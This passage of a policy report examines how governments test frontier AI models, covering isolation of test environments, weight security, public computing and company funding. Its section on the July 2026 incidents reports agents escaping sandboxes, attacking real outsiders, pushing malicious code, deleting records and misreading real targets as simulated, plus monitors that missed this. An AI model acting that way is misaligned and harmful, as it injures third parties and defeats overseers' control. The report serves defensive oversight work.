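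The Federation of American Scientists has also published *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, which proposes a new research centre under the Commerce Department. It argues that the centre could compete with industry for staff while staying independent of commercial interests. The centre would have more distance from the NSA than Liu's four centres, but it would take longer to set up and still need the DOE laboratories for nuclear questions.

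### What to settle before using a laboratory

An agency that wants a laboratory's help should have written answers to these questions before the developer hands over a model:

- *Does the test need secret knowledge?* If it doesn't, a civilian tester with rented computers will usually be quicker and can publish more. If only part of it does, the laboratory can do that part.
- *Does the developer's agreement cover the laboratory?* It should name the staff who may use the model, the machine they will use and whether they can retrain the model or examine its internals.
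- *When will the computer be free?* A "best effort" is not enough for a 30-day review. The laboratory should promise a number of GPU-hours and a start date.
- *Who pays?* The 2024 memorandum moves no money, so an agency with a small budget needs a separate contract or an appropriation from Congress.
- *Who else at the laboratory works with the developer?* Testers should not work on joint projects with the company, and their managers should not be responsible for keeping the partnership going. The report should disclose any ties that remain.
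- *Who can read the result?* At least one official at the agency needs the clearance to read all of it. The laboratory should also agree to write an unclassified version that states the main finding, even if it leaves out the evidence.
- *Who can act on it?* If the laboratory finds that a model gives real help with a weapon, someone must have the job of telling the developer at once and deciding whether to ask for a delay.
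- *Will the test survive a political dispute?* Any ban on buying a company's products should exempt safety testing, so that the government doesn't lose sight of a model that the public can still use.

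## Isolating test systems and protecting model weights

A government test can cause harm in two ways. The model may act against people outside the test, or the tester may leak the model's weights or other secrets. AISI had an incident of the first kind in July 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed similar ones the same month.

### The July 2026 incident at AISI

In late July, AISI ran the same hacking challenge 122 times to compare a new practice network with an existing one. It used seven models, with 43 runs on Claude Mythos 5 and 35 on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The developers' filters against hacking were off, and AISI had given the agents access to the open internet because a human attacker would have it too.

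UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions that agents took against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 in nine runs and two by GPT-5.6 Sol in one run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages that later agents found and used, so runs that should have been independent were not.

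AISI found no resulting harm, but said that only human vigilance had prevented it in several cases. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reported that Anthropic also considered the behaviour severe.

The agents already had internet access, so none had to break out of its sandbox. AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible by permitted means. But the prompt explains only part of the behaviour, because some agents attacked outsiders even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

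On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped every run within an hour. The unauthorised actions had begun on 25 July. AISI had general security monitoring but did not monitor the test itself as it ran.

### Replaying the attack

Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated person. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this was an honest mistake by restarting the model from a summary of its work up to just before it submitted the malicious code. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Another AI model simulated the responses from the internet, so the replays put nobody at risk.

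With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The sample is small, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but even 3% is too high for a tester to rely on instructions alone.

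In 100 other simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six models did so in at most 8% of runs, and two of them never did.

Anthropic's newer models attacked much less often than Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks changes in training probably reduced the biased reasoning behind such attacks, but the newer models may have attacked less because they recognised the test. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 considered whether it was being tested in only 2% of runs, and that the newer models considered this much more often. Good results in a simulation are therefore weak grounds for loosening the controls on a real test.

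### The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July. Its agent had escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then broken into Hugging Face. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic reported three incidents on 30 July and found a fourth in August.

Anthropic says all four incidents happened in hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. One of them leaked a password or key, which the model used to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal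 research model stopped when it identified the systems as real, but it carried on in most replays.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September it said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote. It now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue the task.

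Finding such incidents afterwards is hard. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth incident because the company had overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. It then searched 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of a connection. AISI had scanned about 40,000 of its own past transcripts when iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

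UK AISI's agents had internet access and were not told to leave outsiders alone. Anthropic's agents were wrongly told they had no internet access. Models attacked real systems in both cases, so isolation has to work regardless of what the prompt says or how the model interprets it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) accepts this, saying that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

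### Choosing a network for the testbed

Each way of restricting the network makes a hacking test less realistic.

| Network | What the test loses | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | Tools and information that an attacker would find online | A flaw in the sandbox |
| Filtered | Any site the testers did not approve in advance | Approved sites that also accept messages or uploads |
| Simulated internet | Realistic replies, especially if the model notices | Misleading results |
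| Open, with live monitoring | Very little | Harm before the monitor reacts |

Anthropic's default is now for outside testers to work without network access. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) asks them to allow only a connection to the model's API and to keep the API keys where the agent cannot reach them. Testers can recover some realism by installing common hacking tools and copies of public software libraries beforehand. But if a task needs a tool that nobody installed, the model will fail for a reason that would not stop an attacker.

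A sealed sandbox can also break, as OpenAI learned. The models in these tests are getting better at this kind of attack. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models had broken into a well-defended practice network with no deliberately planted way in. Anthropic therefore wants testers to have the model try to escape before the real test, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. AISI published a benchmark for sandbox escapes in March 2026, and in July it described using frontier models to search its research platform for configuration errors.

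A *filtered network* lets the agent reach some sites through a gateway. Approving sites by name is not enough, because the public platforms that supply hacking tools also let users post code and contact strangers. The gateway has to allow downloads and block uploads, or supply local copies of what the agent needs. AISI already used fine-grained controls in all its other tests, and after the incident it decided to add them to its practice networks too. It now requires a justification each time for internet access.

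A *simulated internet* protects outsiders best, because no request leaves the test facility. AISI used one for its replays, with a language model generating the replies. However, the tested models sometimes stated that their tool results were fabricated. GPT-6 Astra did so in 89% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 24%, and the other models in fewer than 10%. A simulation also cannot prove that an attack works, because the language model may show a break-in succeeding when a real server would have blocked it. Simulation is better suited to testing what a model tends to do than what it is able to do.

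Some tests will still need the real internet. Anthropic says it and the tester will decide together whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its task. A government should also allow these tests only when the tester could not answer the question with a simulated or filtered network.

### Monitoring and stopping a test

In a hacking test, almost everything the agent does looks like an attack, so a monitor needs a list of permitted targets and actions to tell permitted attacks from forbidden ones. The agent needs the same list. Anthropic advises testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts about the environment, which may be wrong. Testers should also check that the task has a permitted solution, because agents that can't solve a task within the limits often look for another way.

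Anthropic built a monitor that checks each action before it takes effect. If the agent tries to escape or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. When Anthropic tested its monitors on records of the earlier incidents, this type reliably caught the behaviour. Another type, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's written reasoning that the targets were simulated. Monitors should therefore watch network traffic and commands, which show where an attack is going regardless of what the model writes.

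Monitors will also stop some runs by mistake, and testers should repeat those runs rather than count them as failures.

AISI's response in July is a reasonable model for a stop procedure. It ended all the runs, isolated the machines, cut off staff access to the most capable models and then read the transcripts. It also told GitHub, which hosted the software project, and the two worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and warn users. A government should decide in advance who can order a stop and who will contact the victims, because an agent can do a lot of damage while people argue about whether an incident is serious.

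Unauthorised actions went unnoticed for three days, and AISI then took an hour to stop the runs, so earlier detection would have helped far more than a faster shutdown.

AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after the incident. On 1 October, UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that the institute had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and could now resume most testing. The pause lasted about two months and coincided with September's run of new models. Weak isolation can therefore deprive a government of test results as well as endanger outsiders.

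### Protecting secrets on either side's computers

The second danger is that secrets leak from the tester. Transcripts may contain the developer's secrets and the government's test questions. For the incident investigation, AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers at each could read the full transcripts, while a larger group saw redacted versions.

If the model stays on the developer's computers, the government never has the weights, so it cannot lose them. But the developer can normally see the questions and answers, which rules out most classified tests. The tester also has to guard its API key, because a thief could use it to access a model with its safeguards off. The developer can cancel a stolen key in minutes, which nobody can do with a stolen copy of the weights.

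If the government runs the model, the developer cannot see the test questions, but the government has to protect the weights from outsiders, its own staff and the model under test. A model that breaks out of a practice network might reach its own weights if they are on the same system. The testers should put the weights on separate machines and let only text pass between those machines and the testbed.

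### Secure enclaves

A *secure enclave* is a protected part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner should not be able to read. It could let a developer and a government run a test together without showing each other their secrets:

1. Both sides inspect and approve the program that will run the test.
2. The enclave loads the program, and the chip signs a digital fingerprint of it.
3. Each side checks that the fingerprint matches the approved program.
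4. The developer sends the key to its encrypted weights, and the government sends the key to its encrypted questions.
5. The program runs the test and releases only the results that both sides agreed to.

The fingerprint can cover the weights as well. The government could then check whether the model it tested is the one the developer later released, which is hard to do through an API.

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried this in an early pilot with AISI and Anthropic. The pilot used a small public model and public data in place of real secrets, so it showed that the procedure works but not that it would work for a frontier model, which runs on many GPUs at once. The data must stay protected as it moves between them.

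Approving the program is also difficult. An enclave will run even a program that hides pieces of the weights in the test results, so the government's code needs careful inspection. The developer's software for running the model may be a trade secret, in which case a third party that both sides trust would have to inspect it. Agent tests add another difficulty because the practice network and its tools need many ordinary computers outside the enclave. If the results are only scores, testers cannot read the transcripts to find broken tools or cheating.

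Enclaves are weakest against someone with physical access to the hardware. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from servers with Intel and AMD enclaves. An attacker with those keys could forge the proof that a program is running in a genuine enclave. A developer should therefore hesitate to send its weights to an enclave in a building that the government controls, and a government has the same reason to hesitate before sending its test questions to an enclave in the developer's building. A guarded site run by a third party would reduce the problem, though both sides would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

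For now, enclaves are best suited to tests with fixed questions and automatic scoring, such as a secret set of questions on biological weapons.

### What holding the weights would require

RAND, an American research institute, proposed five security levels for model weights in 2024. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and malicious insiders. Level 4 should stop most operations by the leading state hacking agencies, and level 5 should withstand even their top-priority operations. RAND expected that reaching level 5 would take years and require help from national security agencies.

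A government tester that holds a leading closed model should aim for at least level 4. A tester with weights from several developers would be an especially attractive target. The general security certificates that Britain is asking for at its next public supercomputer fall well short of level 4.

Testers can help protect the weights by limiting how much data can leave the machines. A trillion-parameter model takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, while the 100 million tokens written by the model in the earlier 50-task example take up only about 0.4 gigabytes. If the connection could carry no more than 1 gigabyte a day, the test would run normally, but a thief would need about 1,000 days to copy the weights through it. The limit would not stop an insider from walking out with a disk, so the tester would also need vetted staff, locked rooms and a rule that nobody can access the weights alone.

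Developers themselves find this work difficult. In spring 2026 Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, possibly more than AISI's entire technical staff. The company also cut the number of accounts with permanent access to model weights and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. A testing institute would need similar protection for a model it might use for only a few weeks.

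A tester may also prefer not to hold weights because it could be blamed for a leak. If a model leaked after both the developer and the government had copies, it might be impossible to prove which copy was stolen, and other developers could refuse to share their models until the source was established. A government should therefore ask for a copy of the weights only when neither the developer's interface nor an enclave is sufficient for the test, and it should delete the copy when the test ends.

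## Giving outside researchers public computing power

Governments can also lend computing power to university and non-profit researchers, who choose their own tests and publish the results. The United States does this through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), and California is planning a scheme called CalCompute. Neither gives researchers access to unreleased models, and most NAIRR users work on science or teaching.

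### Why a government might fund outside testers

A professor who finds a flaw in an open-weight model can publish it without asking anyone, whereas officials can tell a government tester to stop publishing, as they reportedly did with CAISI in June 2026. Professors also have less reason than AISI or CAISI to soften criticism, because they don't rely on the developer for early access to its next model.

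Outside researchers can also improve the methods that official testers use. For example, Kapoor and colleagues, a mostly academic team, documented broken tools and cheating in agent tests, and any testing institute can use their findings. Universities also train the people the institutes later hire.

*Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025) warns that the resources for AI research are becoming concentrated in a few companies, and calls NAIRR a critical first step towards spreading them more widely.

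The main objection is that the same money could pay for official testers, who can see models before release. In fiscal 2026 NAIRR received $30 million, nearly three times CAISI's $11 million. If the only aim were to catch a dangerous model before launch, CAISI would be the better investment. Outside research is more useful for checking published claims and for finding problems that official testers have not thought of.

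### From a taskforce to an operations centre

In a 2020 law, Congress told the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's basic research, to work with the White House science office to form a taskforce on NAIRR. The taskforce had 12 experts, four each from government, universities and private organisations, according to NSF. In January 2023 it proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years, mostly on computing and data. It also proposed $55–65 million a year for an organisation to run the system.

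NSF opened a much smaller pilot in January 2024, following President Biden's executive order on AI. Other federal agencies and companies supplied most of the computers, models and software. The pilot continued after Biden's order ended, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan supported expanding it.

The pilot started with 35 projects. By September 2025 it had served more than 400 research teams, and NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* put the total at more than 600 teams and 6,000 students in early 2026. By that September NSF counted more than 800 research projects.

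On 1 September 2026 NSF announced a permanent operations centre. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will run it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center for $35 million over five years (Bruch 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). The centre will help users, build a single website for applications and coordinate the organisations that supply computers. Its budget of $7 million a year is little more than a tenth of what the taskforce wanted for this job, and it pays for services rather than new GPUs.

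### Funding and legal status

Congress included the $30 million for NAIRR in its fiscal 2026 funding law, according to MacKenzie's *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*. The taskforce's plan would have cost an average of $433 million a year, about 14 times as much. If NSF spent the whole $30 million renting H100s at Amazon's American price, it could keep about 660 running for a year.

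Funding for fiscal 2027 is unsettled. A stopgap law keeps the government running only until 11 December 2026. President Trump asked Congress to cut NSF's total budget from $8.75 billion to $3.96 billion, while a House committee approved $7.0 billion, according to COSSA's *Analysis of the FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Bill* (2026). The committee also told NSF to prioritise AI, so NAIRR may do better than the rest of the agency.

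Congress has not yet made NAIRR permanent. The CREATE AI Act would do so, and the House Science Committee approved it 29–0 in June 2026. The Senate version, introduced in April, went to committee, according to BillTrack50's *CREATE AI Act* (2026). Like the testing bills, both versions will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes the act first.

NAIRR is also exposed to political pressure, because although professors can publish without permission, the government can stop funding research on subjects it dislikes. In April 2025 NSF began cancelling grants that the administration considered too focused on diversity, including some on deepfake detection, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*.

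### Applying for computing time

Researchers at American universities, non-profits and some small businesses can apply. NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* also lists federal agencies and federally funded research centres as eligible, so CAISI could probably apply too. Applicants must work in the United States, but most of the machines are open to non-citizens.

Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, describe the process:

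1. The applicant writes a proposal of up to three pages, with a calculation of the computing time it needs.
2. At least two experts review it, in rounds held about once a month.
3. A committee matches successful proposals to machines and may reduce the amount requested.
4. The applicant hears the result within three months.
5. Setting up access takes another one to three weeks.

The whole process can therefore take nearly four months. Open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, so by the time a test starts, closed models may have had the same abilities for most of a year. Start-up projects can use a separate route that gives an answer within two weeks, but it offers only limited time on one machine, spread over up to three months.

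Every supplier, including the AI companies, has a representative on the matching committee. Applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask to hide their proposals from the companies. Researchers who need a developer's API credits do not have that option, so the developer may learn in advance how they plan to test its model.

NAIRR does not pay for researchers' time. In the earlier example of a 50-task test, staff accounted for 85% of the cost, so free computing would remove only a small part of the bill. Many academics would seek the rest from NSF, and the proposed cuts would make that money harder to get.

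A grant also doesn't guarantee that anyone uses the computers. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public terms of ten schemes that give academics access to AI and found that seven, including NAIRR, reported no measure of use or results. In a separate case, Lavinda won 25 places on an AI service for scientists and asked a university for permission to use them. Eighteen days later, the university had sent only an automatic receipt. One case cannot show how common such delays are, but it shows why counting awards can overstate what a scheme achieves. NAIRR already requires progress reports, so NSF could collect and publish figures on use.

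### What a grant can test

Grants vary widely in size. The Nobel laureate David Baker received 5,000 hours on a Texas supercomputer for research on proteins, according to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) presents a request for 50,000 GPU-hours plus time on other AI chips as an excellent example.

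A typical grant is probably between those two figures. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the early pilot had about 3.3 million GPU or node hours to give out. That would cover only 66 grants of 50,000 hours, far fewer than the number of projects NAIRR later supported.

Even a small grant is enough for a basic test of a large open-weight model, but modifying the model or researching how to test it takes much more computing power. *RewardBench 2* is a benchmark for the models that score answers during training. Its 2025 paper reports that running the benchmark on 160 models took about 30 GPU-hours, while the whole project used 55,000, mostly for training models.

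| Work | GPU-hours | Share of a 50,000-hour grant |
|---|---|---|
| Final runs of the 50-task test on a trillion-parameter model | 530 | 1% |
| Holding 16 H100s for two weeks to set up, run and repeat that test | 5,376 | 11% |
| Training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch, as Tice and colleagues did | 20,000 | 40% |
| Retraining every weight of a trillion-parameter model for ten days on 200 GPUs | 48,000 | 96% |
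| All the work behind *RewardBench 2* | 55,000 | 110% |

A serious test also needs many GPUs at the same time. The five newest federally funded machines that Dahan and colleagues list have a total of 1,360 H100-class GPUs, a quarter as many as Isambard-AI. The largest has 608, so retraining a trillion-parameter model would occupy a third of it for ten days, and other users would have to wait.

NAIRR is far too small to build a frontier model. CSET estimates that the early pilot gave out about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of computing in total, roughly a third of the training computation at which the EU presumes that a single model poses a systemic risk.

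### Projects on safety, security and evaluation

In its first call for proposals, in 2024, the NAIRR Pilot gave priority to "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", including ways to test AI systems and protect them from attack. By September 2025, it had six priorities. One combined security and trust with AI methods for scientific discovery, and the others included automation, sensitive data and workforce training.

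NSF's totals do not show how many projects study the safety, security or evaluation of AI. Three of the five projects featured in its two-year review do, but NSF chose those five as highlights, so they are a poor guide to the rest. Government Technology's *2 Years Into NAIRR Pilot, Shared Infrastructure Boosts AI Innovation* describes users working on medicine, farming robots and teaching. If the share were one in ten, which is a guess, there would be about 80 such projects.

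One of the highlighted projects, at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, studied AI coding assistants. *Double Backdoored*, a 2024 paper on the work, found that an attacker who corrupts a small part of an assistant's training data can make the assistant insert malicious code into programs. The researchers did not need a developer's unreleased model to discover this risk, which matters to governments that use such assistants.

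Researchers at Cornell University built KnotGym, a simulation in which AI systems look at images of ropes and try to tie, untie or change knots. The systems did well at untying simple knots but did worse as the knots became more complex. The result is useful for robotics but provides little evidence about whether a model is dangerous.

A third project, the National Deep Inference Fabric, may do more for oversight than either of these. Based at Northeastern University, it uses a NAIRR machine to let researchers study what happens inside large language models. They can learn to use activations and other internal signals on open models, and a government tester could apply the same methods to a closed model if its developer allowed similar access.

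### CalCompute

CalCompute would be a public cloud computing cluster for California, preferably run by the University of California. The idea first appeared in a 2024 AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Lawmakers put it into the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom signed in September 2025.

CalCompute is still a plan and has no GPUs for researchers to use. The act provides for a group of experts from universities, industry and elsewhere to design the cluster, estimate its cost and recommend who should be able to use it, but it does not order anyone to build it. The group's report is due by 1 January 2027, though this part of the act takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

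California may be able to get some federal help. NSF has announced a $100 million programme for state and regional AI computing centres, which will combine money and equipment from governments, universities, companies and charities. The programme is for science and training, so a state that wants to support AI testing would have to reserve computing time for that.

### Making outside research more useful for oversight

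NAIRR's users cannot warn a government about a closed model before release, because they don't have the model. They can test it through an API once it is on sale, with the safeguards on, or study an open-weight model in depth some months later. They can also check a developer's published claims if the developer has released enough detail to repeat the test.

Slow access is the easiest problem to fix. NSF could reserve 5% of the 1,360 newest GPUs for testing important open-weight models as soon as they come out. Those 68 GPUs could hold four models of a trillion parameters each at once, and renting the same number from Amazon would cost about $3.1 million a year. Other scientists could use the reserved GPUs between tests. NSF would also have to approve the testers in advance, since a three-month review would keep them from testing a model when it comes out.

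NAIRR requires users to publish their results, which helps public scrutiny but is a problem when findings are dangerous. A team that discovers how to get instructions for a biological weapon out of a model should be able to tell CAISI and the developer privately. NAIRR has a branch for sensitive data, led by the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy, but it focuses on protecting data such as medical records. NSF could add an exception for dangerous findings, with a deadline for publishing a safe summary so that nobody could use it to hide unfavorable results.

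The testing institutes could also choose some of the outside projects. AISI lends time on Isambard-AI to Geodesic Research, and CAISI could do the same with a small share of NAIRR. It could ask researchers to work on methods it lacks, such as ways to detect deliberate underperformance. CAISI should not choose all the outside projects, because researchers also need to be free to check its work.

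## Relying on computing power and credits from AI companies

When the NAIRR pilot began, its organisers expected about half of the support to come from companies and other private donors. AI developers also give some testers free use of their models, and several have put money into a research fund that AISI runs. A public body that accepts such help may find it harder to criticise the company that gave it.

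The risk depends on who the donor is. If Nvidia gives a university GPU time to test one of Google's models, Nvidia has little direct interest in the result. But if Google gives the university free use of the model, the testers depend on the company they are testing.

### Donations to NAIRR

NSF lists what each donor promised to the pilot. The table shows the largest pledges with a dollar value and some of the main ones without one.

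| Donor | Pledge | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $30 million | $24 million of cloud computing, plus software, training and other support |
| Microsoft | $20 million | Credits for its Azure cloud |
| Datavant | $2.6 million | Tools for linking medical records privately |
| Vocareum | $2.4 million | Online notebooks for 20,000 students |
| OpenAI | Up to $1.25 million | $1 million for research on safety, evaluations and societal impacts, the rest for minority-serving colleges |
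| Voltage Park | 1 million GPU-hours | Research in any field |
| Amazon | Cloud credits, no price given | At least 20 research projects |
| Anthropic | Use of Claude, no price given | 10 researchers working on climate change |

The pledges with a stated dollar value total about $57 million, and Nvidia and Microsoft account for 87% of that. Nvidia spread its contribution over two years, according to NVIDIA's *US National Science Foundation Launches National AI Research Resource Pilot*. If the other donors did the same, the pledges came to about $29 million a year, almost as much as Congress gave NAIRR for fiscal 2026. Fierce Sensors' *NAIRR pilot gets $30M from Nvidia, $20M from Azure* reported at the launch that federal agencies and the private sector would each provide tens of millions of dollars.

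These figures are only a rough guide to what researchers received. Companies probably value their gifts at list prices, which are higher than their costs, and many didn't state a value. According to NSF, the cloud company Voltage Park promised time on H100 GPUs. That time would cost $5.2 million at Amazon's US price and could keep 114 of the GPUs running for a year. Researchers can spend cloud credits only on what the donor offers. For large jobs, Microsoft offered A100 GPUs, which are a generation older than the H100.

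### Discounts for government customers

Hewlett Packard Enterprise proposed discounts on supercomputers if NAIRR expands. AI developers have offered much larger discounts on their chatbots. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for US agencies, announced that each agency could use ChatGPT Enterprise or Claude for a year for $1.

Such deals cover office work rather than testing, but they make a bad test result more expensive for the government, because an agency whose staff use the model every day would have to replace it, probably at a much higher price. The British government has similar ties to AI companies. According to Parallel Parliament, a minister told Parliament in March 2026 that Anthropic was building an assistant for the government's website and that OpenAI was working with the Ministry of Justice. The minister's department runs AISI, which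 tests both companies' models.

### Company money in AISI's Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project funds outside research on how to make AI systems do what people intend. It started in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, charities and companies, including Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. OpenAI and Microsoft joined later, and the total reached £27 million, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

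OpenAI gave £5.6 million, or 21% of the £27 million fund. Amazon offered up to £5 million in cloud credits, according to the UK government. It is unclear from the announcements whether the fund includes those credits. If it does, OpenAI and Amazon supplied up to 39% of it. AISI did not say how much Anthropic or Microsoft gave.

More than 800 teams applied in the first round. AISI shortlisted 101, and expert reviewers and a moderation board helped choose the 60 winners. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company's money did not influence selection and only allowed the fund to support more projects that had already passed review. The timing makes this believable for the first round, but in later rounds the people who choose the topics will know which companies might give again.

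AISI could manage without this money. The government's 2025 Spending Review set aside £240 million for the institute, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, so OpenAI's gift equals about 2% of its public funding. AISI would find it much harder to replace early access to OpenAI's models.

### Who pays for the tokens

It is unclear who pays for the tokens in AISI's and CAISI's pre-release tests. The best public clue is a British contract notice, DSIT's *API Access OpenRouter* (2025). The department paid £104,000, excluding VAT, for a year's access to OpenRouter, which resells many developers' AI models. At the rates in the earlier 50-task example, this would cover the final runs of about 19 tests.

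The notice does not mention AISI, so other teams in the department may have used the contract, and OpenRouter mostly sells models already on the market. The contract therefore shows that AISI's parent department pays for some model use, but not whether AISI pays to test an unreleased model with its safeguards off.

Outside researchers usually receive much less in free credits. Anthropic's programme for safety researchers gives $1,000 in credits, sometimes more, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025). In the 50-task example, $1,000 pays for 72 of the 500 attempts needed. Anthropic's standard usage policies still apply, so a researcher may need special permission to test dangerous requests.

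### How METR and Apollo deal with company support

METR does not accept money from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses "significant free tokens" from the companies for its evaluations, research and engineering. Its funding comes mainly from foundations and individuals, with some from AISI and from a small contract with the EU's AI Office.

METR's founder, Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to donations from AI company employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. Barnes also listed free model access among METR's conflicting incentives. METR has since stopped accepting donations from these employees, but it still accepts free model tokens.

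Free credits can also make a tester careless about its usage. In March 2026 attackers stole one of METR's API keys and spent about $600,000 worth of free credits over three weeks. METR (2026) explained that it had no natural limit on spending because it was not paying, and that it could not set a cap on keys of that kind. Its staff were also accustomed to heavy usage and frequent error messages from pre-release tests. A bill or a prepaid balance would probably have revealed the theft sooner.

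Apollo Research, by contrast, generally asks companies to pay the market rate for its work, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses payment that depends on the result and any other grants from companies it evaluates, and it removes staff from evaluations of companies in which they have a financial interest.

Free tokens may leave a tester feeling vaguely indebted, while a contract spells out what each side owes the other. But an evaluator that depends on contracts for its income has a reason to please clients who might hire it again. A government institute can avoid both problems more easily than either organisation because it has public money.

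### How a donor could influence a test

AI companies that give testers computing power or credits can stop providing them. Developers have withheld models from AISI, but there is no public case of one cutting off a tester's credits over a critical report. The possibility of losing this support may still influence testers, even if no company withdraws it. In METR's pilot with four developers in early 2026, companies could leave without METR disclosing it, as long as they had not yet approved the use of their private information. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and left.

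Donors also influence which subjects researchers study, as the NAIRR pledges show. Anthropic reserved its gift for climate research, so those ten researchers could not use it to look for dangerous abilities in Claude. OpenAI offered credits for research on safety and evaluations, which could produce findings that embarrass the company. Both gifts are small compared with the rest of NAIRR, but a researcher with no other funding has to follow the donor's priorities.

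The best evidence that companies influence what testers publish comes from METR itself. In a footnote to its report on the pilot, METR wrote that its need for good relationships with companies affected the design of the process and smaller decisions. It objected to relatively few redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions.

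METR stands by those conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the public report, although some had that right under earlier agreements. METR was also describing its general dependence on companies, including for private information and staff time. Paying for the tokens would have removed only part of that dependence.

A developer that runs the model can normally see the test questions, whether or not the tester pays. A company that donates credits may see more, because it can read the NAIRR proposals that request them. There is no public evidence that a company has used this information to prepare for a test.

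Technology can reduce this problem. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which, according to three Google DeepMind researchers, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

Testers may also favour a donor without meaning to. They might give it the benefit of the doubt when a result is unclear, or stop looking for flaws a little sooner. This bias would be very hard to detect in a single test, and the evidence for it comes from other fields.

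### What medical research suggests

Medicine has the best evidence on whether funding is linked to research results, because researchers can compare thousands of studies with different funders. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) examined 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The company-funded studies were 27% more likely to find that a treatment worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 60% of the other studies found that a treatment worked, about 76% of the company-funded ones would.

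Standard checks of study quality did not explain the gap. A well-run trial can still favour the sponsor, for example by comparing the sponsor's drug with a low dose of a competitor's. Trials with disappointing results may also go unpublished. The equivalents in AI testing would be a low token limit or an unpublished test, and readers of a final report might not notice either.

The comparison has limits. Drug companies often design the trials they pay for, while AISI and CAISI can choose their own tests. Drug companies may also put more money into treatments with a better chance of working, which would explain part of the gap.

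A drug company wants its drug to work, but it is also less obvious what result an AI developer wants, because a high score on a hacking test can both advertise a model and lead officials to restrict it. When a model breaks into a practice network, the logs record it regardless of who paid for the tokens, so bias is more likely to affect what testers try and how they describe what they find.

### The case for accepting company help

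Without donations, many academics could not test large models. A tester who refuses free tokens may have to set a lower token limit and so make a model look safer than it is, which may be what the developer wants. AISI warned in July 2026 that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

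Paying would not make a tester independent either, because an unreleased model is not for sale and only its developer can provide it. AISI's budget did not help it get access to Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic withheld the model.

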